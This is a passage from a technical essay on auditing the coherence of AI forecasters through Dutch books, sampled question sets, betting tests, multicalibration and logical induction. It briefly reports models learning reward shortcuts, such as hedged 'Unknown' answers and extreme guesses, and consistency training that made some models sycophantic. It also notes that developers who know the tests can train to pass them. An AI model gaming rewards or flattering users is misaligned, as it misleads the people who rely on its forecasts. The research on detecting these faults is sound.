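| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, but its detailed results support only 15%. The frequentist score improved by 4%. Training on outcomes therefore helped a little on average but made one of the most basic errors considerably worse, which the total score doesn't show.

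Dragonevskiy saw a similar effect in a small model trained only to answer factual questions correctly. In ten runs, its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to an average of 83%, but its median negation score went from 0.237 to 0.282.

Models trained with rewards based on outcomes can also learn shortcuts. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only through a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the opposite shortcut, in which a model learns to make extreme predictions because they sometimes earn high rewards, even without good reasoning. They suggest but do not test extra rewards for related questions. For example, a model that forecasts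 an election might also have to predict who will lead the polls in October, so that it gains less from an isolated lucky guess.

### Training for coherence

Researchers have also trained models to be more coherent. Andrews cites an early example by Betz and Richardson (2023), who used self-training to improve the coherence of language models that had learned from synthetic data.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested coherence over time by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so each later probability should, on average, equal the present one. This is called the martingale property. If the probabilities instead drift in a predictable direction, a trader who knows that direction can buy an answer before its price rises.

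The probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained the model to give the settled probabilities from the start, which greatly reduced the drift. Putting a few of the model's ordinary answers in the prompt also helped.

Accuracy stayed about the same, and calibration did not improve consistently. On one set of science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 before training. After training, it was 0.085 with five ordinary answers in the prompt and 0.194 with one. Kim and colleagues conclude that a lack of drift is necessary but not sufficient for sound probabilities, and they warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as readily as true ones.

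Pres and colleagues expect similar trouble from coherence training in general. A model can satisfy a consistency rule by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. Pres and colleagues also cite a study by Africa and Mani (2026) of models built for controlled experiments. Consistency training made some of those models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user's beliefs.

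In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training for coherence sometimes produced an empty forecaster, whose probabilities were consistent but had little to do with the facts. The experiments trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions and added a penalty equal to the best bettor's profit on two kinds of pairs: a statement with its negation, and the same statement in two formats. The median negation score fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs lost much of their ability to track the truth, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some of the failed answers were 50% for every statement, while others were extreme and agreed with each other but were mostly unrelated to the truth.

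A second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then avoided collapse. The median negation score fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, slightly above the 83% for models trained on facts alone. A further test separated the two penalties:

| Training | Median negation score | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
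| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on known answers alone reduced the negation errors, since a model that learns the correct answers for both a statement and its negation tends to answer them consistently. It did not reduce the disagreement between formats, which fell only when the model was also trained against the bettor.

The method was less stable on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The model's negation score fell to zero, but one of four runs dropped to 51% accuracy on facts. Even before this training, the model gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for most statements. A model that gives a statement 100% and its negation 0% passes the negation check whether or not the statement is true, so part of the model's apparent coherence came only from its extreme probabilities.

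The bettor in these experiments traded only pairs of answers. Training with it also improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on transitivity, a rule about three statements that the model had never trained on. For example, if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The average transitivity score fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. The improvement did not extend to conjunctions, statements joined by "and". In the first experiment, their average score was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after.

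## Choosing which linked questions to ask

An auditor with 1,000 base questions can form about 166 million triples and 41 billion quadruples from them. The questions in each set can then be joined with "and", "or" and "not" in many ways. There are 16 logically distinct ways to combine two yes-or-no questions and 256 ways to combine three. A model giving a thousand answers a second would need 479 days to answer just one compound question about each quadruple. Paleka and colleagues gave most of their forecasters 5,000 question sets, and 5,000 quadruples would be about one in eight million of those available here.

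The linear program checks a set of answers completely, but the auditor must first decide which answers to collect. If the auditor draws quadruples one at a time, by any method, the probabilities of the possible choices on each draw add up to 1, so at most 1,000 of the 41 billion quadruples can have a chance of 1 in 1,000 or better on that draw.

### Favouring simple checks

The trading firm gives less weight to traders further down its list. An auditor can do something similar by writing each check as a program and drawing a program of *b* bits with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>. No program may be the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. One program, such as "pick any question and ask for its negation too", can cover many sets of linked questions.

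Every check that a program can describe then has some chance of being selected, just as every efficient trader has some weight in the firm. But the chance falls quickly as programs get longer. In 5,000 draws, the auditor will probably draw any given 12-bit program, but has only about one chance in 215,000 of drawing a given 30-bit one. Specifying an arbitrary one of the 41 billion quadruples takes 36 bits. The method therefore finds faults that follow a short rule and almost never finds isolated ones.

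If the programming language has a built-in command for negation, negation checks are short and so come up often. The auditor's choice of language therefore reflects a judgement about which faults are likely.

### Drawing sets at random

Random sampling gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the kind of fault. Suppose a fraction *f* of the sets in a pool contain a violation, and the auditor draws *n* sets independently. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs

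(1 − f)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

If 0.1% of the sets contain a violation, this comes to 2,995 draws.

| Share of sets with a violation | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Number of such sets among 41 billion quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 414 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 41 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4.1 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 41,000 |

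The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the pool, which makes sampling attractive when the pool is huge. The last column shows the drawback. After 2,995 draws without a violation, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of the quadruples have one, but tens of millions still could. If only one quadruple has a violation, the chance of finding it in 5,000 draws is about one in eight million.

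The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the auditor draws from. Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions concern the same election. They form 120 of the 166 million possible triples. An auditor who draws 2,995 triples uniformly has about a 0.2% chance of including any of those 120, so a model could be incoherent on all of them and almost certainly pass.

The auditor could instead sort the questions into 100 topics of ten and check every triple within each topic. That is only 12,000 triples, but this would miss every fault that spans two topics. Likewise, an auditor who never draws more than nine questions at a time will miss the fault in the ring of ten votes, because any nine of the answers are coherent.

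The auditor must also draw the sets after the model is final, because a developer who knows them in advance can train the model to pass. Fresh draws can also be used during training. Paleka and colleagues suggest picking a few checks at random for each question, so that training against many checks at once takes little compute.

Random sampling, like the class of traders, doesn't require the auditor to guess what kind of fault to expect. But a trader can follow a pattern from one day to the next, while each random draw is independent of what earlier draws found.

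### Scoring sets for relevance

Drawing base questions uniformly at random mostly produces odd combinations. For each check that joined several base questions, Paleka and colleagues therefore kept only the 200 combinations out of 2,000 that scored highest for relevance.

With 1,000 base questions, 2,000 combinations would be 0.4% of the pairs, or one in 83,000 of the triples, so most of the selection happens before any scoring. The scoring concentrates the audit on questions people might plausibly ask, where errors probably matter most, but it gives no guarantee about the rest. The failure rate among the top 200 combinations shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the rate among the other 1,800.

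An auditor can fix that last problem by drawing combinations at random, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance of selection, and dividing each result by that chance when estimating the overall failure rate. Every candidate keeps a positive weight, as in the trading firm.

Relevance scores can still miss incoherence between questions that look unrelated. Andrews and Sarkar found that a note about a phone's battery could make a model's forecasts less coherent, and no relevance score would have led an auditor to try it. The scoring model may also share weaknesses with the model under audit. If both miss the link between two questions, the audited model will answer them incoherently and the scoring model will rate them as irrelevant to each other.

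### Training an adversary

A trader receives the market's prices before placing its orders. The closest equivalent in an audit is a second model that chooses new questions based on earlier answers. Paleka and colleagues suggested one such adversary. Andrews proposes another, which would also receive the penalties computed so far, such as the guaranteed profit on each earlier set of questions. Neither proposal has experimental results yet.

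The auditor doesn't need to trust the adversary. If the linear program finds a Dutch book against the answers to the adversary's questions, the bets prove that those answers are incoherent. If it finds none, the auditor learns only that this adversary, with this much training, didn't expose any incoherence. That result doesn't bound the failure rate, because the adversary avoids typical questions by design.

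A reward for finding violations also creates an incentive to cheat. The easiest way to produce an apparent violation is to write a faulty negation. Andrews's design avoids some of this by building the sets from a list of basic outcomes, so that the logical links are known before anyone writes the questions, though the wording still has to match those links.

An adversary works best when finding a small fault helps it find a larger one. If a model is slightly incoherent about two candidates in an election, adding questions about the other candidates may reveal a larger fault. The ring contains no smaller faults, so an adversary that adds one question at a time would score zero until it added the last one. Unless it already knows the pattern, it does no better than random sampling at finding faults like this.

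### Betting on questions that resolve

All four methods look for Dutch books, which the auditor can find without knowing any outcomes. When some questions will later resolve, the auditor can also bet on the results, which can expose a model that is coherent but wrong. Shafer (2019) builds a general method of statistical testing on this idea in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, using mathematics he developed with Vovk.

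In Shafer's example, a weather forecaster decides each day what to forecast. A sceptic starts with $1 and each day buys a bet at the forecaster's odds, never risking more than the money accumulated so far. If the sceptic has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster. The sceptic must place each bet before the outcome is known, but doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

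Suppose a model gives each event in a series a 60% probability, and the auditor suspects that 80% of them will happen. For each $1 of capital, the auditor can buy a bet that pays $1.33 if the event happens and $0.50 if it doesn't. The bet is fair at the model's odds because its expected payout is 0.6 × $1.33 + 0.4 × $0.50, or $1. Each payout is the auditor's probability for that outcome divided by the model's. Shafer recommends these payouts because they make capital grow fastest in the long run if the auditor is right.

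If 80% of the events happen, the auditor's capital grows by about 10% per question and reaches $20 after about 33 questions. If the model's 60% is correct, the capital shrinks by about 10% per question.

Luck can also make a bettor rich, but Ville's inequality limits how likely this is. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, so every bet is fair. A bettor who starts with $1 and never risks debt then has an average capital of $1 at any later time. If the bettor stops on reaching $20, and this happens with probability *P*, the average is at least 20*P* dollars, so *P* can't exceed 1/20. More generally, such a bettor reaches $1/α with probability at most α, however long the betting continues.

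To reject a model at the 5% level, a single bettor must turn $1 into $20. The auditor can check the total every day and stop as soon as it reaches $20. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would raise the rate of false alarms.

Linked questions need care because the argument requires each forecast to account for the outcomes so far. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of five questions that all depend on the same court ruling. A bettor who starts with $1 and stakes everything on "yes" five times in a row at those prices ends up with $32 half the time, even though every probability is correct. The auditor can ask for a new forecast after each result, or divide the $1 among the five questions and add up the payouts, which come to at most $2.

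Shafer notes that this kind of test has little to do with de Finetti's coherence, because a coherent forecaster can still lose heavily in the outcome that occurs.

### A million bettors

An auditor rarely knows in advance which bet will expose a flaw in a model, but trying many bets and reporting only the winner is misleading. In Shafer's example, a scientist tests 20 factors at the 5% level, staking $1 on each. The scientist loses the first 19 bets, and the last pays $20. Because the scientist staked $20 in total and got $20 back, the tests together provide no evidence.

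The same accounting works for *K* bettors who bet continuously. The auditor gives each one an equal share of $1 and adds up their capital. The total is also the capital of someone who bets at fair odds, so Ville's inequality applies to it. If only one bettor succeeds, that bettor must multiply their share by 20*K*, or 20 million if there are a million bettors, to bring the total to $20.

| Number of bettors | Growth the successful one needs | Doublings | Questions needed at 80% against 60% |
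|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | 4.3 | about 33 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 times | 14.3 | about 108 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million times | 24.3 | about 184 |

With a million bettors instead of one, the successful bettor needs only about 20 more doublings, because it reinvests its winnings. The trading firm's bound also divides each member's winnings by a constant, but it has to cover traders whose winnings add up rather than compound. A trader who makes a cent a day needs a million times as long to win a million times as much.

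The dollar can also be split unequally. If a bettor whose program is *b* bits long starts with 2<sup>−b</sup> dollars, it needs *b* more doublings than a single bettor that starts with the whole dollar. At the growth rate in the table, a 40-bit program would need about 300 more questions, even though it could share the dollar with a trillion others. Simplicity weighting therefore requires a manageable number of questions, though it was unworkable for drawing sets at random.

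The mixture still takes a lot of computation because the auditor has to run every bettor, so a million bettors need about a million times as much per question as one. Like the trading firm, the mixture has limited losses, includes every bettor on its list, and exposes a model whenever one bettor does well enough. The auditor can also reach a verdict after finitely many questions, which isn't possible with exploitation, but has to wait for outcomes.

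Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, a reply to Shafer, objects that there are endless possible betting scores and that researchers need a reason, based on the goals of their study, to choose one over another. Using a mixture of bettors makes the choice matter less, because a poor bettor can lose only its share of the capital, but the auditor still has to decide which bettors to include.

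### Calibration on every identifiable group

Betting accumulates evidence against a model. Two related standards define what it means for a model to pass every test in a chosen class. They come from research on algorithms that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, but they also apply when the individuals are questions drawn from a fixed pool.

Ordinary calibration can conceal large errors. If half the questions in a group are certain to resolve yes and the other half are certain to resolve no, a model that answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated on the group.

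*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once. A model is α-calibrated on a group *S* if, for each probability *v* it gives, the questions in *S* that received *v* have an average true probability within α of *v*. The definition allows exceptions for a fraction α of the group. A model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in it. If half the questions are certain to come true and the collection includes that half as a group, a model that always answers 50% fails.

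A model calibrated on every possible group would have to be almost perfect, because one possible group consists of exactly the questions that turned out to be true. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who points to such a group after the fact. The model may have overlooked something, or the result may be chance. They therefore count only groups that an efficient program could have picked out beforehand. Logical induction limits its traders to efficient programs for the same reason.

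### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put the same idea in terms of telling real outcomes from simulated ones. A program called a distinguisher receives a question *i* and an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, *o*, or a simulated one, *õ*, which comes from tossing a coin weighted by the model's probability. The distinguisher then outputs 0 or 1. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every distinguisher *A* in the class satisfies

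|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε

No test in the class can do much to tell the real world from the one the model describes. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four versions of this condition, according to what else the test can see. They illustrate the versions with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival.

| Level of access | What the board sees besides patients and outcomes |
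|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Sample | The program's prediction for each patient in the sample |
| Oracle | Its predictions for any other patients the board asks about |
| Code | The program itself |

At the sample level, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, because each class of distinguishers corresponds to a collection of groups of similar complexity.

An auditor who asks linked questions works at the oracle level. After seeing one question, the auditor can ask the model about that question's negation or about a conjunction that contains it. Dwork and colleagues prove that these follow-up questions give oracle-level tests their extra power over sample-level tests. If the auditor has to ask every question before seeing the case, and may keep only a short summary of the answers, any model that passes a suitable set of sample-level tests will also pass the auditor's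 tests.

The extra power can be large. For example, the known ways of counting the groups of *k* people in a network who all know one another become much slower as *k* grows. A distinguisher that couldn't compute this number alone can still check the model's answer. It asks the model how many such groups of *k* − 1 there are among each person's acquaintances, which is an easier problem. It then adds up the answers, divides by *k* and compares the result with the model's answer for groups of *k*.

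Dwork and colleagues use a chain of such checks to prove that, if counting these groups is as hard as researchers believe, some fast distinguishers can be satisfied only by a very slow model. But at the two lower levels, a model never has to be much more complex than the distinguishers to pass, however complicated the world is. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to question a model freely, instead of only seeing its past predictions.

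An incoherent model can fail this standard. Suppose the pool contains every question together with its negation, all equally likely. A distinguisher receives a question and an outcome, then gets the model's probabilities for the question and its negation. If the two probabilities add up to at least 110%, it outputs the outcome; otherwise it outputs 0. Exactly one statement in each such pair is true, so half the real outcomes are 1, compared with at least 55% of the simulated ones. If a tenth of all questions belong to such pairs, the distinguisher's average output is higher on simulated outcomes than on real ones by at least 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005.

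An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 could let this model pass. Outcome indistinguishability averages over the pool, so, like random sampling, it can miss violations that are small or rare. The linear program would find a Dutch book in any one of these pairs.

The standard also accepts models whose errors no distinguisher in the class can detect. If half the answers are certain to be "yes" and the rest "no", but no efficient program can tell which are which, a model that always answers 50% passes. Similarly, the traders in logical induction can't exploit a price of 10 cents on a contract that pays $1 if an unpredictable digit of pi is 7.

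Testing with distinguishers keeps the trader ideal's requirement that a model pass every test in a class, with each test limited in how much it can compute. It replaces unlimited winnings with a fixed tolerance, so finite data can settle whether a model passes. Distinguishers are also more flexible than traders in one respect, because neither of a distinguisher's outputs is good or bad in itself, whereas a trader's profit always counts against the market. Only the difference between the distinguisher's outputs on real and simulated outcomes matters.

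### The cost in resolved questions

Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can check a finite class by trying every distinguisher in turn on the same sample. If the auditor fixes *K* distinguishers in advance and draws resolved questions independently, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that

n = 2 ln(2K/0.05) / ε²

questions are enough to measure every gap to within ε, with 95% confidence. For ε = 0.05, one distinguisher needs about 3,000 questions and a million need about 14,000. As with the bettors, a million tests need only a few times as much data as one.

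Building a model that passes is harder than testing one. The method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly looks for a group on which the model is poorly calibrated and corrects the predictions for that group. The number of outcomes it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but its running time grows linearly. The corrections rarely reduce accuracy, and when they change the predictions a lot, they improve it. Repairs that only make answers coherent with one another have a weaker record, because they use no outcomes.

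Researchers recently worked out how much data this takes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to a common measure, the average gap between predictions and outcomes in the worst group. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Task and method | Growth with the target error ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
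|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | ε<sup>−7</sup> | 10 million | 100 trillion |
| Multicalibration, algorithms from 2022 and 2023 | ε<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, algorithms from 2025 | ε<sup>−3</sup> | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Calibration on the whole pool only | ε<sup>−2</sup> | 100 | 10,000 |

The 2026 paper proves that ε<sup>−3</sup> is the best possible rate when the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. A lower bound from 2025 was only ε<sup>−5/2</sup>, and it didn't apply to models that randomize their predictions. For a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at ε<sup>−2</sup>, because the model can record the average outcome for each combination of groups.

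The proof also shows that a small class of tests can constrain many probabilities. It uses about 1/ε kinds of case, with outcome probabilities that rise from one kind to the next. A model that is calibrated only on the whole pool can give them all the same probability. But if the groups are chosen well, a multicalibrated model has to get most of the individual probabilities nearly right, even with far fewer groups than kinds of case. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² outcomes, and there are about 1/ε probabilities to estimate, which gives the rate of ε<sup>−3</sup>.

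*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the upper bound to other kinds of forecast. Its bound is the sum of two terms, ε<sup>−(k+2)</sup> and ε<sup>−2</sup> log |G|, where |G| is the number of groups and *k* depends on the kind of forecast. When *k* is 1, the first term is the familiar ε<sup>−3</sup>. Only the second term depends on the number of groups, so when the target error ε is small, an auditor can add a great many groups before needing noticeably more data.

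Computation is the tighter limit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a notoriously difficult problem. It requires finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does so. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Faster methods exist for collections with a helpful structure, so an auditor who wants to cover billions of groups has to choose groups that such a method can search.

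## Why a trained network is not a logical inductor

Fixed checks, random draws and distinguishers each borrow something from logical induction. A bolder proposal is to use the criterion itself as the standard for an audit, by running bounded traders against a network's answers and failing the network if any trader can exploit it. That proposal needs four premises:

1. A record of a model's answers can settle whether the model meets the criterion.
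2. A system with limited computing power can meet it.
3. Something reliable decides which outcomes are still possible.
4. The model has one price for each statement.

None of them is true of a trained network as it stands, though an auditor can repair some of them.

### A finite record leaves the verdict open

An auditor can't tell from 1,000 days of a model's prices, however good or bad they are, whether the model is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

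The proof copies a trader from one market to the other. Suppose the markets have the same prices from day 1,001 onwards, and a trader exploits the first. Its formulas may refer to old prices, such as the price of φ on day 6, so they could produce different orders in the second market. The copy therefore replaces every reference to a price from the first 1,000 days with the first market's price, as a constant. From day 1,001, the copy places the same orders as the original at the same prices. Their net worths can differ only because of trades on earlier days, and by at most a fixed number of dollars, so the copy's losses are still bounded and its winnings are still unbounded.

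So an auditor can't pass or fail a model based on 1,000 days of prices. Even if the model prices every statement at 50% on all of those days, its later prices might be those of a logical inductor. A model with 1,000 flawless days might still price "1+1=2" at 50% on every later day.

The auditor can't set a deadline after which a theorem still priced at 50 cents counts as a failure, because no program can calculate deadlines that every theorem's price will meet. If one could, we could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do in general. We would run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the sentence and the other for a missed deadline, which would show that the sentence isn't a theorem. For example, the second search might find a price of 98 cents after the day by which the sentence would cost more than 99 if it were a theorem.

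If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a missed deadline never does. If it isn't a theorem, the logical inductor's price for it settles below $1 and eventually misses a deadline. Together, the two searches would therefore decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no procedure can do. So there can be no general rule for setting the deadlines, though this doesn't rule out deadlines for particular sentences.

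An auditor can repair this mismatch by replacing unlimited winnings with a threshold that can be checked with finite data, such as a bettor turning $1 into $20. The verdict then covers only the answers the auditor collected, or the pool they came from, and not an endless run of the model's answers.

### Frozen prices

Logical induction describes prices that change as a reasoner works things out. Developers usually fix a network's weights before release, so if an auditor repeats a question under identical conditions with random sampling switched off, the answer stays the same. According to *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a market whose prices never change fails the logical induction criterion, even if they are perfectly coherent.

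Suppose the deductive process never reports the results of an endless series of coin tosses. The first *m* tosses have 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible sequences of results, exactly one of which is correct. Coherent prices for these sequences add up to $1, so at least one sequence costs at most 2<sup>−*m*</sup> dollars. A trader works through all the sequences in order of length, one a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares and buys some of today's, spending at most $1. Since prices never change, every sale returns exactly what the trader paid, and it never has more than $1 at risk.

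When the trader reaches the cheapest sequence of ten tosses, it can buy 1,024 shares for at most $1. They would be worth $1,024 if that sequence were right. For twenty tosses, the shares would be worth over a million dollars. The trader's highest plausible net worth therefore has no limit, which counts as exploitation even though the trader sells the shares the next day for what it paid and never makes a profit.

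This is a better reason to doubt the criterion as an audit standard than to doubt frozen networks. A logical inductor's prices approach a fixed list, and a market that used that list from the start would also fail the criterion. An auditor can change a network's prices by letting it reason for longer each day or by adding new facts to its prompt. The network's answers can then improve over time, but a limit on its computation causes a separate problem.

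### When a trader can compute the price

The continuity rule protects a market from traders that bet on a sentence like χ ("this sentence's price today is below 50 cents"), but it restricts only how their orders depend on the price. A trader that can work out the price in advance doesn't need its order to depend on the price.

Suppose a program computes a market's prices in polynomial time. Let χ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the day-*n* price of χ<sub>n</sub> is below 50 cents". Such a sentence exists because arithmetic can describe any program and a standard construction lets a sentence refer to itself. An efficient trader has time to run the same program on day *n* while writing its strategy. It writes "buy one share" if the price comes out below 50 cents and "sell one share" otherwise. Each order is a constant, which the definition of an expressible feature allows, so the trader obeys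 the continuity rule.

| Price of χ<sub>n</sub> | Truth of χ<sub>n</sub> | Order | Most the trader could lose before settlement | Gain after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | True | Buy one | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| $0.49 | True | Buy one | $0.49 | $0.51 |
| $0.50 | False | Sell one | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $0.90 | False | Sell one | $0.10 | $0.90 |

The trader gains at least 50 cents on every share. It never risks more than 50 cents at a time, because it waits until the deductive process has settled one sentence before it trades another. The wait always ends, because computing a price takes finitely many steps. Arithmetic can therefore prove or refute each χ<sub>n</sub>, and a deductive process that lists the theorems of arithmetic will eventually include the answer. The gains add up without limit, so the trader exploits the market. Therefore, no logical inductor over a theory like Peano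 arithmetic can have prices computable in polynomial time.

A similar trader appears in a forum post, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, which considers sentences of this form about a market whose prices take *f*(*n*) steps to compute. It argues that traders with time polynomial in *f*(*n*) can work out which of these sentences are true, so any second market that withstands such traders must price the sentences correctly in the long run. If *f*(*n*) is a polynomial, ordinary efficient traders have enough time to do this, so the first market would also have to price these sentences about itself correctly, which is impossible.

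A trained network does a limited amount of computation for each answer. Whatever its size or training, it fails the literal logical induction criterion, even if that limit grows polynomially from day to day. An auditor can pose the problem by asking a chatbot for the probability of this statement: "You will give this statement a probability below 50%." The statement is true if the chatbot answers below 50% and false otherwise, so every possible answer is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Losing money on such statements doesn't distinguish a careful model from a careless one, since no definite answer avoids the loss.

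### Giving traders less computation

The natural reply is to give traders less computation than the model has. The definition allows this, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on traders would produce less capable inductors.

Whether a market withstands a class of traders depends on how much computation the traders have compared with the market. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* illustrates this with a market that withstands all polynomial-time traders. Taking its prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before, gives a series that withstands even exponential-time traders, because the market has had far more time to compute before each price. For example, an exponential-time trader on the fourth of these days is trading on day 65,536 of the original market, where the polynomial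 limit already allows that much computation.

*logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves that a predictor can't, in general, do as well as every rival with the same time limit, even allowing for a constant factor in the score. The proof uses a sequence of bits in which some take a basic amount of time to compute, others twice as long, others three times as long, and so on without end. Any predictor has time only for bits up to some multiple of the basic amount, and a rival with time for the next multiple gets more bits right. Both count as having the same limit because such limits ignore constant factors. The post leaves open whether a predictor could match every rival whose limit is substantially smaller than its own.

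An auditor could therefore limit each trader to, say, a thousandth of the computation that the network uses for one answer. The trader could then no longer run the network to find out what it will answer. This limit removes the guaranteed failure and is also practical, since most coherence checks need only a few additions and comparisons.

Another defence is for the network to randomize its answers. Suppose it answers 49% or 51% to its own version of χ<sub>n</sub>, with equal chances, and a trader has to place its order before the draw. If the trader buys one share, it gains 51 cents when the answer is 49% and loses 51 cents when the answer is 51%, so its average gain is zero. The same is true if it sells. But the network then no longer has a single price, so this defence abandons another of the four premises.

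A logical inductor withstands traders partly because it has more computation than they do, and partly because the market-maker in the logical induction algorithm receives their orders before it sets prices. A frozen network answers without receiving any orders, and it isn't updated after losses.

A simple trader gains at least 1 cent from the earlier model that gives A and B a probability of 0.7 each but "A and B" only 0.3. If the weights are frozen and the auditor asks the same three questions every day, the trader gains at least $3.65 a year, forever. The network may have used a trillion times as much computation as the trader, but none of that computation was used to prevent this trade. Even χ<sub>n</sub> remains a problem if the network always answers 50%, because a trader can sell a share every time without computing anything.

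A developer can imitate the market-maker by retraining the network after each round of betting, treating each new version as a day. The developer can also use a program that adjusts the network's answers before anyone sees them, as ArbitrageForecaster did. Both methods protect mainly against the trades the developer included. In the experiments with a trained bettor and with ArbitrageForecaster, improvement did not reliably carry over to other checks.

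Retraining also creates a conflict over secrecy, because the market-maker has to see every strategy, whereas an auditor has to hide the tests from the developer. Openness does no harm in the logical induction algorithm because the firm eventually includes every efficient trader, which leaves no gaps in coverage. A finite set of tests always has gaps, and retraining against those tests can shift errors into them.

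Limiting the traders' computation therefore makes it conceivable that a network will pass, but gives no reason to expect it, because a frozen network has no market-maker whatever the limit. An auditor can still use traders to measure how far a network falls short, just as a Dutch book can be used to measure incoherence even though no one expects a score of exactly zero.

### Settling everyday claims

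A deductive process can search for proofs of arithmetic statements. But no program can generate tomorrow's election results, so the original definition doesn't cover most of what people ask a world model.

A small change to the definition fixes this. Each trader receives the deductive process's list up to the previous day, and counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the day number plus the length of that list. The list can then include facts that no program could predict. For example, a sensor might produce one bit a day, and on day *n* the process adds either "bit *n* is a 1" or its negation. The logical induction algorithm still works with a natural modification. An auditor could add the results of forecasting questions to the list in the same way.

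The change allows outside facts onto the list but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Paleka and colleagues used an AI search service to determine the outcomes of questions generated from news articles, and in their tests it was wrong less than 5% of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing average scores, but the remaining errors can invalidate a betting test.

Suppose a model gives each of a series of events a 99% chance, all of these probabilities are correct, and the record reverses 5% of the outcomes at random. About 5.9% of the events will be recorded as not having happened, instead of 1%. An auditor who bets on the higher figure receives $5.90 for each $1 of capital when the recorded outcome is "no", and about 95 cents when it is "yes". Starting from $1, the auditor's capital grows by about 6% per question and reaches $20 after about 53 questions. By the usual 5% standard,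 the auditor would then reject a perfect forecaster because of clerical errors.

A single contradiction in the record has the opposite effect and lets every model pass. Suppose the record contains "at most one candidate can win", and then adds a news organisation's declaration that one candidate won and its later declaration that another did. No world fits everything in the record. From then on, no trader has any plausible net worth, and the values from earlier days are finite in number, so they have an upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in one of their proofs that nobody can exploit any market in that case.

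An auditor can avoid such contradictions by recording "the news organisation reported that Smith won" instead of "Smith won". Conflicting reports can then both be on the list without ruling out every world. But the bets then concern what the record will contain, which may differ from what happened.

Coherence checks can be run without knowing the outcomes, but they rely on assumptions about how the questions are related, and those assumptions can be wrong. Suppose an auditor assumes that exactly one of "the bill will pass this year" and "parliament will reject the bill this year" must be true. A model gives each a 40% chance, leaving 20% for the possibility that parliament never votes. These answers are coherent, but the linear program would report a guaranteed profit of 0.1. A bettor who buys one ticket on each for a total of 80 cents, expecting to collect $1, loses all 80 cents if there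 is no vote.

Paleka and colleagues used language models to write and check such links, so some false ones could have passed. Even among single questions, only 242 of the more than 500 they collected from forecasting sites passed their quality checks, which tested, for example, whether the terms for deciding the answer were clear. They also had to let conditional questions resolve to neither yes nor no, since the condition might never occur. A world in logical induction makes every sentence either true or false, so an auditor has to translate such questions before the definitions apply.

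Andrews recommends building questions from a list of basic outcomes, which removes this risk for some subjects, such as combinations of rain in Boston, no rain in New York and at least an hour of sun in Boston. The method can't handle a claim like "the reform will make the health service fairer", because people disagree about which outcomes would make it true. For such claims, both the links and the outcomes depend on somebody's judgement.

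### What counts as the model's price

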